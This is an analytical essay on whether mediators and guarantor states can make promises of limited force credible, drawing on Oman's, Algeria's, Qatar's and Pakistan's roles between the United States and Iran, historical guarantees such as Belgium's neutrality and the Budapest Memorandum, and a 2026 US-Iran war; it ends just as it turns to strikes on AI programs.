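Besides delivering letters, Oman helped to free three American hikers whom Iran had arrested in 2009. Their release gave Washington some evidence that the Omanis could reach people with authority in Tehran. In the summer of 2012 two American officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, flew to Oman to meet an Iranian delegation. The two governments kept the channel secret through eight rounds of talks.

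Secrecy made it easier to discuss concessions that opponents at home would have attacked. Pauly writes that in August 2013 the United States offered to consider very limited uranium enrichment in Iran under close monitoring. Under an interim agreement reached that November, Iran capped its enrichment at 5 percent and stopped installing centrifuges in return for access to $7 billion of its frozen assets.

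Sullivan told Pauly that the Iranians had also asked the United States to promise not to attack and, he believed, had sought wording that would cover Israel too. The final nuclear agreement of 2015 contained no such promise. Oman could pass the request along, but it could not restrain the United States or Israel.

A host also could not protect the agreement from a change of government. The Iranians asked what would happen if a Republican won the presidency. Richard Nephew, an American sanctions official, recalled the reply that such agreements tend to last and that the rest of the world would criticize a president who withdrew. Trump withdrew in 2018 and reimposed the sanctions despite criticism from other governments.

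#### The meeting of June 15, 2025

Oman was mediating again in the spring of 2025. On June 12 its Foreign Ministry (2025) announced that the sixth round of indirect talks would take place in Muscat on Sunday, June 15. Israel attacked on June 13, killing commanders and scientists and bombing nuclear sites. The next day Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, called off the meeting. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said any talks would be "unjustifiable" during the attacks, according to Times of Oman's *Iran-US talks in Muscat cancelled* (2025). An American official said Washington was still committed to negotiating, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Sunday's U.S.-Iran nuclear talks cancelled, Oman says* (2025).

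Oman had truthfully announced a meeting that both parties had accepted, and Israel was not one of those parties. Araghchi objected to the attacks and did not blame Oman. But the scheduled date had seemed to offer a few days of safety. According to the New York Times, Iran's leaders had prepared for an Israeli attack if the talks failed, and did not expect one before Sunday.

Invented numbers can illustrate how Oman lost the ability to reassure Tehran by announcing a meeting. Suppose Tehran puts the chance of an Israeli attack within the week at 30 percent. It expects a meeting to be scheduled 90 percent of the time if no attack is coming, but only 20 percent of the time if one is. When Oman announces a meeting, Tehran should lower its estimate to about 9 percent. After June 13, Tehran might conclude that a meeting is equally likely in both cases, because an attacker may welcome the cover.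 The next announcement would then leave its estimate at 30 percent, even if Oman is honest.

Oman could not easily restore confidence that its invitations meant safety, because it could not tell what Washington had known about Israel's attack beforehand. Trump said on June 12 that he did not want Israel to strike while an agreement seemed possible, but after the attack he said he had known about it in advance. To restore that confidence, a host would need a commitment from Washington to restrain Israel while talks are scheduled, and some way to penalize Washington if Israel attacked anyway.

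### Algeria: promises with a bank account behind them

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days, and the United States froze Iran's assets. Neither government would release what it held first, because it did not trust the other to follow.

Algeria, which served as intermediary, solved this by taking commitments from each side separately and publishing them as its own declaration, known as the Algiers Accords. Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and its attachments set out the exchange:

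1. The United States would move Iranian gold, cash and securities worth about $7.96 billion into an escrow account, one that a third party controls until both sides have met the conditions. Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986) records the transfer on January 20, 1981, to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Once the central bank confirmed that the money had arrived, Iran had to let the hostages leave immediately.
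3. The Algerian government would certify that all 52 had safely left Iran.
4. The central bank would then order the payments. About $3.67 billion would go to New York to repay bank loans and $1.42 billion would stay in escrow for disputed debts. Iran would get the remaining $2.87 billion.
5. Over the following months, the United States would transfer further Iranian deposits held in American banks. Half of each transfer would go to Iran and half into a security account, until that account held $1 billion.
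6. A tribunal of nine arbitrators would decide Americans' claims against Iran and pay successful claimants from the security account. Each government would appoint three arbitrators, and those six would choose the rest.

Until Algeria certified the departure, either government could cancel the arrangement on 72 hours' notice, and the money would return to the United States if the hostages had not left by then. Iran could see the money in Algeria's name before it gave up the hostages, and the United States knew that Iran would not be paid until it released them. Algeria only had to judge whether 52 people had left Iran, which anyone could check. The hostages flew out on January 20, and the money moved the same day.

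The accords also contained promises that had much less behind them.

| Promise | Who would judge it | What followed from the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Iran frees the hostages | Algeria | Algeria's central bank pays out the escrow, or returns it |
| Iran pays American claimants | The tribunal | Payment from the security account |
| The United States lifts its hostage-crisis trade sanctions | The tribunal, if Iran complained | An award that Iran could try to enforce in any country's courts |
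| The United States stays out of Iran's internal affairs | The tribunal, if it treated the pledge as binding | Possibly an award, with no money set aside to pay it |

The last promise comes closest to a promise of limited force. The United States pledged a policy "not to intervene, directly or indirectly, politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs." Iran's parliament had demanded a firmer promise that Washington would "in no way interfere". The American negotiator, Warren Christopher, refused any explicit limit on future actions and agreed only to state that nonintervention "is and from now on will be" American policy. Iran accepted the weaker wording, so it had some warning of how Washington would later read it.

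In 1996 Iran complained to the tribunal about American sanctions and alleged covert operations. The United States replied that the pledge was a political commitment with no legal force. It added that even a binding pledge would cover only Iran's internal affairs and would not stop Washington from responding to Iran's conduct abroad.

The promise to lift sanctions had a similar gap. Washington lifted the crisis sanctions on the day of the accords, as promised. It banned most imports from Iran again in 1987 and nearly all trade in 1995, and in each order the president said he was responding to new Iranian actions. The same punishment had returned for a different reason, which Pauly calls entanglement. Iran's negotiators had evidently learned from such experiences by 2015, when they obtained a clause in the nuclear agreement against reimposing the same sanctions under another justification.

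The tribunal has not decided the 1996 case after thirty years. Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34*, a commentary by London barristers, discusses 2026 reports that Iran had filed a new case under the same pledge over American military operations since early 2025. According to the commentary, Washington is likely to argue that strikes on a nuclear program concern international security. That argument would be harder to make if the aim was regime change. The tribunal takes these cases in order, so a ruling could be many years away. At 5 percent interest, compensation due in thirty years is worth less than a quarter of its face value today, so it does little to reduce what a target loses by wrongly trusting a pledge.

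Even the security account depended partly on goodwill. Iran had to replenish it whenever it fell below $500 million, and the United States later complained to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal that Iran had failed to do so. The account held Iranian money to cover claims against Iran, and the United States had made no matching deposit to back its pledge of nonintervention.

Escrow suited the hostage exchange because neither side needed to trust the other about that bargain once the aircraft had left and the money had moved. A state that promises not to attack, however, has to keep its promise every day. To back that promise with an escrow arrangement like Algeria's, it would have to leave its own money in the account for as long as the target needed protection.

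### Qatar: an account that Washington could still close

The 2023 prisoner deal, which moved $6 billion to Qatar, looked similar, but Washington could still block every payment after it got its prisoners back.

Thomas (2023), in *Statement of Clayton Thomas*, testimony to Congress by a Middle East specialist at the Congressional Research Service, explains that the $6 billion could pay only for food, farm goods, medicine and medical devices, and would go to approved sellers outside Iran, rather than to Iran, under American oversight. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the deputy treasury secretary told Democrats in Congress that Washington and Doha had reached a "quiet understanding" not to move the money, according to Chalfant (2023), in *U.S., Qatar agree not to release $6 billion to Iran*. Al-Monitor (2023) reported Secretary of State Antony Blinken as saying that the United States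 kept the right to freeze the funds. By that reading, Washington had broken no promise, though Iran protested.

| | Algeria, 1981 | Qatar, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When Iran got paid | At once, after the hostages left | Purchase by purchase, after the prisoners left |
| Who could stop a payment | Neither side, once Algeria had certified | The United States, at any time |
| Could a new dispute interfere? | Hardly, since the exchange took a day | Yes, and one did within weeks |

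Qatar had made commitments to both governments, but it had much more to lose by defying Washington. Thomas points out that the United States could deny any bank that handled the money access to the American financial system. Qatar also hosts a major American military base. Thomas also warned that Iran might stop using Qatar as an intermediary, but that threat proved weak. Iran needed intermediaries too, and Qatar helped arrange the ceasefire between Iran and Israel in June 2025.

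The $6 billion in frozen Iranian funds was still in Qatar in mid-2026. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, announced that Qatar would release it, but American officials denied that any frozen assets had been released (Subash, 2026, *Iran claims $6 Billion of frozen resources to be released from Qatar*). On June 30, Qatar confirmed that it had not transferred the money and that the 2023 terms still applied, according to Sky News Arabia.

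A target that wants money as security should therefore ask who can put pressure on the bank as well as who owns it. If the account is in a country that depends on the striking state's currency and troops, the striking state can still go back on its promise by pressing that country to block the money.

### Governments that promised to act

Whether a guarantor's promise helps depends on what the guarantor would lose by a breach, and on what it could do about it.

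#### Belgium, 1839–1914

In 1839 Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia recognized Belgium as an independent and permanently neutral state and guaranteed the settlement. The guarantors included the states most likely to march through Belgium.

When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a new treaty with each of them rather than rely on the 1839 treaty guaranteeing Belgian neutrality. It promised that if either violated that neutrality, Britain would help the other defend it. Both armies stayed out of Belgium. They could reach each other without crossing it, so the treaties may not be the only reason, but because of them both governments knew exactly what Britain would do.

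Germany received no such clear warning before 1914. Its plan for defeating France ran through Belgium, and on August 2, 1914, Germany demanded free passage for its troops. It promised to leave after the war, respect Belgium's independence and territory, and pay for any damage. Germany made this promise of limited force when it was about to break the guarantee it had inherited from Prussia. Belgium refused. Germany invaded on August 4, and Britain declared war that night.

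Britain had a great deal to lose, because a hostile power on the Belgian coast would threaten its shipping and shores. It also kept its word, although historians disagree about whether it would have fought for France anyway. But its army was small, and German troops entered Brussels on August 20, three days before the British fought their first major battle. They occupied most of Belgium for four years.

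A guarantee gives little protection if the guarantor can win only a long war and the attacker expects to win quickly. The prospect of war with Britain did not deter Germany, because German planners expected to beat France within weeks, before British help could matter. The British cabinet had also put off its decision until the last days of the crisis, which left Berlin some hope that Britain would stay out.

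#### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum of 1994

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch them. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had sent the last warheads to Russia by mid-1996.

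The memorandum was much weaker than the Belgian treaty. American negotiators chose the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. The three governments promised to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons. In any other dispute over the commitments, they promised to consult.

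Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, but the Russian foreign minister refused to meet his Ukrainian counterpart. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions but at first withheld weapons. They had no territory or troops at stake and mainly stood to lose credibility with other states they wanted to disarm. That loss would come slowly, and other countries would share it. Britain and the United States had the military means to help, but fighting Russia directly would have risked nuclear war.

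After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both governments sent Ukraine large quantities of arms and imposed far heavier sanctions, though the memorandum required neither. The response did Russia great harm, but the mild reaction in 2014 had given Moscow reason to expect a weaker one.

#### Syria's chemical weapons, 2013

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and President Obama threatened a limited strike on the Syrian government. Russia, Syria's main ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. The United States and Russia agreed on terms in September, and Obama held off. By June 2014 Syria had shipped out the last of the roughly 1,300 tons of chemicals it had declared.

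Russia was well placed to persuade Syria. It armed the government and protected it in the Security Council, so President Bashar al-Assad could believe that Moscow did not want him tricked. In Kydd's second model, this kind of mediator is well suited to reassuring a target. Russia would also have lost influence and perhaps a naval base if American strikes had weakened Assad.

Russia could not prevent an American strike, however, and the United States never renounced one. President Vladimir Putin had said that disarmament would work only if Washington gave up the use of force. The final terms left the threat of force in place, which probably helped to keep the shipments moving.

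Russia was a poor guarantor of Syria's side of the bargain. In resolution 2118 the Security Council said it would impose measures if Syria failed to comply, but imposing them required another vote, which Russia could veto. A second major sarin attack, on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killed more than eighty people in April 2017. Russia vetoed a resolution condemning it and later blocked the renewal of the panel that had blamed the Syrian government for the attack. Russia had the power to punish Assad, but doing so would have hurt its own ally.

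The United States responded to the 2017 attack by firing 59 cruise missiles at one air base. A year later, after another suspected chemical attack, it struck three sites together with Britain and France. Each operation lasted one night. By then Russia had troops in Syria, and General Joseph Dunford, the most senior American military officer, said planners had chosen the 2018 targets to reduce the risk to Russian forces. Trump had his own reasons to avoid a longer war, but the presence of Russian troops probably did more to limit the strikes than the 2013 agreement did.

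#### Lebanon, 2024

The ceasefire of November 27, 2024, stopped a war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed movement. Israel agreed to end offensive operations in Lebanon and to withdraw within sixty days. Lebanon agreed to prevent attacks on Israel and dismantle unauthorized military sites, starting in the south. An American general chaired the monitoring committee, which also included France, Israel, Lebanon and the UN peacekeeping force.

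The agreement preserved each side's right of self-defense, and Israeli media reported a separate American letter supporting Israel's freedom to act against threats. Israel missed the withdrawal deadline, kept troops on five hilltops after an extension expired in February 2025, and carried out frequent air strikes that year. By November 2025, UN peacekeepers had counted more than 10,000 Israeli air and ground violations, mostly flights through Lebanese airspace. Israel argued that Hezbollah was rearming and that the Lebanese army was doing too little to stop it.

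The United States was much better able to act than Britain had been in 1914, because it could have delayed deliveries of the aircraft and bombs Israel was using, without using force itself. But it wanted Hezbollah disarmed as much as Israel did, so it lost little when Israel kept striking. The committee could investigate complaints but could not impose penalties, and the United States, which chaired it, had little wish to impose any itself.

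Israel did not resume the full-scale war in 2025. The committee may have helped by giving the two armies a place to raise disputes, and it passed some Israeli complaints to Lebanese troops, who then searched the sites. Hezbollah's weakness is at least as good an explanation. The group had lost most of its senior commanders and rarely fired back, so Israel could keep attacking at little risk and without a larger war.

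## The 2026 war with Iran: mediated promises under test

Lebanon's 2024 ceasefire failed to stop Israeli strikes partly because the United States, which chaired it, did not want to penalize them. Iran faced a harder version of this problem in 2026 because the United States was one of the attackers. Pakistan, Qatar and other governments arranged several pauses in the war and helped Iran obtain a written American promise not to attack, but American forces bombed Iran again nine days after President Trump signed it.

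### The endorsement of 2015

Iran had already learned that a Security Council endorsement might give it little protection. On July 14, 2015, it agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States to limit its uranium enrichment and admit inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. Six days later, the Council unanimously endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231.

Trump withdrew from the agreement on May 8, 2018, and reimposed American sanctions, although UN inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles. The Council could not penalize the withdrawal because the United States could veto any resolution to do so. The unanimous vote had been good evidence of what the Obama administration wanted, but not of what the next president would want.

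The resolution did contain an automatic penalty, known as snapback, but only for Iran:

1. Any of the other parties could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to perform its commitments.
2. The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution keeping the old UN sanctions lifted.
3. If it passed none, the sanctions returned. A permanent member that wanted them back could make sure of this by vetoing the resolution.

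China and Russia thus gave up their power to block the return of sanctions. Permanent members will sometimes accept a rule that bypasses their own vetoes, then, at least when the penalty falls on another state. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, citing Iran's breaches of the enrichment limits since 2019, and the sanctions returned a month later.

Israel was not a party to the agreement, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the day it was announced that Israel was not bound by it. Even if every American president had kept the agreement, Iran would still have had to worry about an Israeli attack.

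### Oman's talks before the attack

The United States and Qatar mediated the ceasefire that ended the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Eight months later, the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran.

Oman was again carrying proposals between Washington and Tehran when the attack came. It had hosted a round of talks in Muscat on February 6, 2026, and mediated two more in Geneva on February 17 and 26. Meanwhile, the United States assembled its largest force in the region since 2003. Iran could learn little about American intentions from the buildup, because Washington would have needed the same ships and aircraft whether it meant to pressure negotiators or start a war.

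On February 27, Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, told CBS News that a deal was within reach and that Iran had agreed not to stockpile enriched uranium. Technical talks were due to start in Vienna the following week. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Albusaidi had been vouching for Iran to an American audience, but Tehran needed someone to vouch for the United States. Washington had made no public promise to hold its fire while talks were scheduled, so Oman had no such promise to pass on. For the second time in nine months, Iran had been bombed shortly before a meeting Oman had arranged.

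### April: one ceasefire, two descriptions

Pakistan, which borders Iran and had good relations with Trump, became the main intermediary. In late March it delivered a fifteen-point American proposal. Iran rejected it and made five demands, including guarantees against future American and Israeli attacks. Iran also turned down a Pakistani draft for a 45-day ceasefire because it wanted a permanent end to the war. On April 7, Washington time, the United States and Iran accepted a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, had proposed.

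Sharif announced that the ceasefire applied everywhere, including Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Hezbollah. Netanyahu said it did not include Lebanon, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance agreed with him. Within hours Israel launched its heaviest strikes on Lebanon since the war began. Iranian media then reported that Iran had paused shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas.

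In Kydd's second model, a mediator that badly wants peace is tempted to be too reassuring, and Sharif's announcement fits that pattern. But he may have honestly reported what he thought Washington had accepted. Either way, Iran learned that Pakistan's description of an American promise might not match Washington's.

Pakistan still had some influence in Tehran. According to Pakistani sources, its diplomats persuaded Iran not to retaliate on the night of April 8. Vance then led an American delegation to Islamabad, but the talks failed on April 12, and the next day the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on April 21 and kept the blockade in place. The two sides still exchanged fire occasionally, including two rounds of strikes in the week before they announced a new agreement, according to Global Issues' *Guterres welcomes US-Iran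 peace deal as ‘critical step’ toward ending conflict* (2026).

### What the June memorandum said

Pakistan, Qatar, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey supported the talks that led to the agreement of June 14. Trump, Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian and Sharif signed it on June 17 as the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding. The table draws on the text in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026).

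| Subject | What the two governments agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A permanent end to military operations by both countries and their allies, including in Lebanon; no new attacks or threats | Who would judge a breach, and what would follow |
| American forces | The blockade to end within 30 days; no additional forces; withdrawal from Iran's "proximity" within 30 days of a final deal | What counted as proximity |
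| Strait of Hormuz | Iran to use its "best efforts" to provide safe passage, free of charge for 60 days | Which route ships would take, and who would run the strait afterwards |
| Money | Immediate waivers for Iranian oil exports; release of frozen funds; a plan for at least $300 billion in reconstruction | How to release the funds, and who would pay for reconstruction |
| Nuclear program | No nuclear weapons; no change in the program for now; at a minimum, dilution of enriched uranium in Iran under international supervision | Whether Iran could continue to enrich uranium |
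| Monitoring | An "executive mechanism" | Its members and powers |
| Final deal | Negotiations for up to 60 days, with extensions by consent; endorsement in a binding Security Council resolution | Nearly all the details |

In the first paragraph, the two governments promised "not to initiate any war or any military operation against each other". Iran's negotiators had asked for such a promise before the 2015 agreement but had not received one.

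The memorandum had no guarantor. Sharif signed it, but it gave Pakistan no role if either side attacked. It also had no clause on breaches. The closest provision was that talks on the remaining issues would begin only after both governments had started to carry out the paragraphs on fighting, the blockade, shipping, oil waivers and frozen funds, and would depend on their continuing to do so. An American official quoted in The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026) described the arrangement as a "dial" that Washington could turn to give Iran more economic relief for better behavior.

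Each side would therefore have to punish the other's violations itself. That can work when they are trading sanctions relief for nuclear concessions, because either can stop delivering if the other does. It protects Iran much less against bombing. Iran could respond to an attack by leaving the talks, but a government that has decided to bomb probably no longer expects much from them.

The promised Council resolution would not have helped in the first 60 days, because the promise not to attack took effect on signature and the resolution would come only at the end. Chatham House's *The US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026) points out that the memorandum's legal status was unclear, since a formal treaty would have needed the Senate's consent, and that a binding resolution would have settled the status of the final deal. Even with a resolution in place, the United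 States could have vetoed any attempt to enforce it.

Israel's position was also unclear, because the two governments had promised on behalf of "their allies in the current war" but Israel had not signed. Chatham House judged that Israel was unlikely to show the restraint the memorandum required in Lebanon, and that this would be a lasting source of instability.

Both governments were using the same document. China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) summarizes the version Tehran published, whose terms match the American ones on all these points. The later disputes were about what the terms meant and who had broken them.

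### Bürgenstock and the first breakdown

The White House sent the text to Congress on June 18, and Vance said the 60 days began that day, according to Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026). That put the deadline in mid-August.

Two days later, Iran's military announced that it had closed the Strait of Hormuz because Israel was still bombing Lebanon. Iran argued that the United States had broken the memorandum by failing to restrain its ally. The American military said ships were passing normally. Vance met the Iranians at the Swiss resort of Bürgenstock on June 21, four days after the two governments had promised not to threaten each other. Michigan Public's *U.S. and Iran agree to 'roadmap' for final deal, mediators say* (2026) reports that, as they met, Trump wrote online that the United States would hit Iran "very hard again" if Iran's allies in Lebanon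 did not stop causing trouble.

The talks nevertheless produced more machinery than any earlier round. According to the mediators' statement, Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement* (2026), the parties agreed on:

- a roadmap for reaching a final deal within 60 days
- a High Level Committee to oversee the talks
- working groups on nuclear issues and sanctions, and another on monitoring and disputes
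- a communication line to prevent incidents in the Strait of Hormuz
- a "de-confliction cell" with Lebanon, which the mediators would help run, to see that the fighting there stopped

The statement gave none of these bodies the power to rule on a breach or impose a penalty. The two sides' own chief negotiators would lead the group on monitoring and disputes. The statement also did not list Israel as a member of the Lebanese cell, although Israeli strikes were among the main things it had to prevent. Still, on June 21 the UN force in Lebanon recorded no attacks by either side for the first time since fighting began there on March 2. Netanyahu said the same day that Israeli troops would stay in southern Lebanon.

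The communication line did not prevent the next clash. On June 26 Trump accused Iran of using drones to attack ships in the strait, and American forces bombed Iranian missile and drone stores and coastal radars. They struck again the next day after another reported attack on a ship. Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain.

By June 29 both sides had agreed to stop their attacks and meet again, according to an American official cited in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. The channel between the two governments let them end an exchange of fire after three days, but neither had faced any consequence for starting or continuing it beyond the damage the other inflicted.

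### The collapse in July

The repaired ceasefire lasted nine days. On July 8 it collapsed after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, and the United States began about two weeks of strikes on coastal areas and infrastructure. The United States also restored the blockade. Iran fired at countries that hosted American forces, killing at least three service members in Jordan and one in Iraq.

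The attacks then stopped for several days. ABC7's *Mediators see progress in diplomatic efforts to halt Iran war* (2026), an Associated Press report of July 27, quotes the American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, as saying Trump was giving the talks "a little bit of room". Qatar and Pakistan were trying to bring both sides back to the memorandum, while Iran said it was receiving messages but not negotiating.

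The two governments gave incompatible accounts of who had broken the agreement.

| | American account | Iranian account |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Iran attacked ships that it had promised to let pass safely | Iran was entitled to manage traffic for now, and the United States undermined this by supporting a route close to Oman |
| Strikes on Iran | They answered Iranian attacks on shipping | They violated the memorandum |
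| Lebanon | Iran's allies had to stop causing trouble | The United States had to make Israel stop, and did not |

Both accounts have some basis in the memorandum. Attacking merchant ships is hard to reconcile with "best efforts" to provide safe passage. But the memorandum also left it to Iran to restore traffic and arrange safe passage, so Tehran could argue that ships needed its permission. Neither government had reserved a right to answer a breach with air strikes. Washington could invoke self-defense if Iran attacked American ships or troops, but that argument is weaker when the ships are not American.

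No impartial panel existed to judge violations, so each side acted on its own reading. Such a panel might have ruled that Iran had broken the shipping clause first and that the American response was too large. On July 10, Iran's UN ambassador warned that Iran would not consider itself bound by the memorandum if American violations continued, according to PressTV's *Iran UN envoy warns country won’t be bound by MoU* (2026). PressTV belongs to Iran's state broadcaster, so its report is reliable evidence of Tehran's position but not of who was at fault.

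The 60 days ran out in August without a final deal. Intermittent fighting continued, and talks at the UN General Assembly in September did not end the dispute.

### What a binding guarantee would have to bind

Iran's demand for guarantees predates the war. In the nuclear talks of April 2025, its negotiators asked for protection in case the United States withdrew from or violated a new agreement. In autumn 2026 Iran was still reluctant to make firm commitments without a guarantee that American concessions, such as permission to export oil, would be permanent. On November 30 an Iranian official said Tehran had not answered a letter from Vance proposing new talks because it doubted that an answer would lead to anything except another broken commitment.

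A promise can be binding in several ways, and they offer Iran very different protection.

A treaty would bind the United States under its own constitution, but needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. In May 2025 two leading Republican senators said an agreement could win Senate approval only if Iran dismantled its enrichment program completely, which Iran refuses to do. A later president might also withdraw from a treaty.

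A Security Council resolution would make a breach unlawful whatever Congress did. That could influence allies that care about legality when Washington asks to use their airfields. But in Chatham House's judgment, the UN Charter already prohibited the February 28 attack, which went ahead anyway. A second prohibition would add little unless it came with a consequence that the United States could not veto.

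Snapback shows that such a clause is legally possible. A resolution could provide that limits on Iran's enrichment would lapse thirty days after an attack unless the Council voted to keep them. Iran could block that vote only if a friendly permanent member, such as Russia or China, vetoed it. The United States would have to accept the clause in advance, and it could object that Iran might provoke an attack to escape the limits. The clause also would not compensate Iran for what the attack had destroyed.

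The remaining possibility is an outside government that would penalize the United States for resuming its attacks. Some reports in early November suggested China for the role. China could do more economic damage to the United States than Qatar or Pakistan could, but it would have to put its own trade at risk for Iran's sake.

### Qatar's drafts

Qatari mediators gave Iran a new draft deal on October 25. An official briefed on the talks told reporters that it set out seven days of steps, with each side taking one a day, and that several countries would act as guarantors (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Qatari Mediators Present Iran with New Deal to End the War*, 2026).

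Small daily steps reduce what either side can lose by going first. If Iran's concessions are worth 14 in total, it risks losing all 14 by making them at once, but only 2 at a time by making them in seven equal parts.

However, the schedule protects Iran less as it goes on. Suppose that each Iranian step is worth 2 to the United States and that resuming the strikes would bring it a net gain of 5. If it resumes after the fourth day, it gives up three more steps worth 6 in total, so it should wait. After the fifth day it would give up only 4, which is less than it would gain by resuming, and after the seventh it would give up nothing.

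| Strikes resume after | Value of the Iranian steps given up | Further expected penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Day 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Day 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Day 7 | 0 | 5 |

If Iran foresees this, it may refuse to take the last steps, and the United States would then have less to lose by attacking on the earlier days too. The guarantors would therefore matter most after the week ends, and a convincing guarantee for that period would also make the first day safer.

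Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey were natural candidates for guarantor because they had backed Qatar's mediation. Saudi Arabia had the clearest means of penalizing Washington, as it had shown by halting the American escort mission in May, but it relies on American forces for protection against Iran. Qatar and Turkey also host American forces, and Egypt receives American military aid, so punishing Washington would hurt their own interests too. A guarantee from these countries would be more believable if they had agreed beforehand on a modest, automatic penalty, such as closing their airspace to American strike aircraft for a month after any renewed attack.

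Third parties had more influence as lobbyists than as enforcers. In late October, Saudi and Turkish officials asked Trump to allow more time for diplomacy, while Netanyahu pressed for a joint attack right after the November elections in the United States. Qatar said that the United States and Iran were studying proposals and had agreed to avoid escalation, according to an early November report in The Jerusalem Post, *Qatar says US, Iran reviewing proposals to end war*.

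A later Qatari text appears to be simpler. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), published on December 5, describes an interim agreement in three stages:

1. The United States would lift its blockade and release some Iranian funds, and Iran would let international inspectors into the nuclear sites that had been bombed.
2. Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz under an arrangement it had made with Oman.
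3. Negotiations on the nuclear program would begin.

Xinhua's summary mentions no guarantors. Iran was studying the text, and the White House had not responded. The second stage depends on an arrangement with Oman that the United States rejected.

On December 3 Vance met officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates at the White House to hear their assessment of Iran's position and make sure they delivered a consistent message. Qatar talks mostly to Iran's civilian leaders and security council, while the Emirates had opened a channel to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. Using two channels can reach more of the people who must agree, but Iranian leaders may also hear two versions of the American position. Trump telephoned the emir of Qatar the next day. Pezeshkian said that Iran still wanted a peaceful settlement if the United States respected the law, but direct talks had not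 resumed.

### What the mediators achieved

Pakistan and Qatar helped arrange the April ceasefire, the June memorandum and the pause at the end of June, and they were active when the strikes stopped in late July. They gave two governments without diplomatic relations several ways to communicate, and divided a large bargain into parts that the two could discuss separately.

The mediators probably deserve only part of the credit for the pauses. By late July experts were asking how long either side could keep up its attacks, and whether the United States was running short of interceptors, though Waltz denied that it was. Fuel prices were also rising ahead of the American elections. A mediator can help governments stop fighting if they already want to, which is useful but less than making them stop.

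None of the mediators added to the consequences the United States would face if it resumed the war. Iran also could not learn much from their assurances. Iranian fire had hit Qatar early in the war and could hit it again if fighting resumed, so Qatar badly wanted a deal, and Iran had reason to discount its encouragement. Qatar's drafts were more useful to Iran than its opinion, because Iran could judge the terms for itself.

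### Did the strait break the truce?

The truce may have failed because of a dispute over shipping in the strait, which had little to do with American promises. According to Washington, Iranian attacks on ships came before the American strikes in both June and July. Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) also identifies the strait as the crucial issue in the months of deadlock that followed. If Iran was determined to control shipping and the United States to prevent it, the truce could have collapsed even if Iran had been certain that Washington wanted nothing else.

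Iran's interest in the strait and its fear of attack are hard to separate, though. Closing the strait is the most effective penalty Iran can impose by itself, and on June 20 it tried to impose that penalty in response to Israeli strikes in Lebanon. A target with no guarantor has good reason to keep that option. This would also explain why Iran objected to a shipping route near the Omani coast. If ships could pass safely without Iran's cooperation, Iran would lose much of its power to punish a renewed attack.

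But Iran also seems to have wanted control of the strait for its own sake. Its five demands in March included both guarantees against attack and international recognition of its sovereignty over the strait. If control had been only a substitute for a guarantee, Iran would have had less reason to ask for both. The June memorandum also left open the possibility of charging ships after 60 days, so control might have brought in money.

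The shipping dispute therefore better explains the breakdown in July. Doubts about American promises matter more in explaining why Iran would not return to talks in November, because an Iranian official gave them as the reason. A guarantee against attack might have made Iran more willing to compromise over the strait, but someone would still have had to decide which route ships could use and whether they had to pay. Mediators could have dealt with those questions without the power to punish Washington, for example by naming a neutral maritime authority in the memorandum and suspending both sides' claims until it ruled. They were still working on a mechanism for ship traffic in late July, more than two weeks after the truce collapsed.

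## Could any third party guarantee that strikes on an AI program will stop at delay?

A third party vouching that an attack on an AI program will stay limited would have less to count than a neutral authority in the Strait of Hormuz, which could have counted the ships that Washington and Tehran were fighting over. No state has openly bombed a rival's data centers to slow its AI research, so any judgment about how a third party would perform is an inference from other wars and formal models.

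### Who has proposed such attacks

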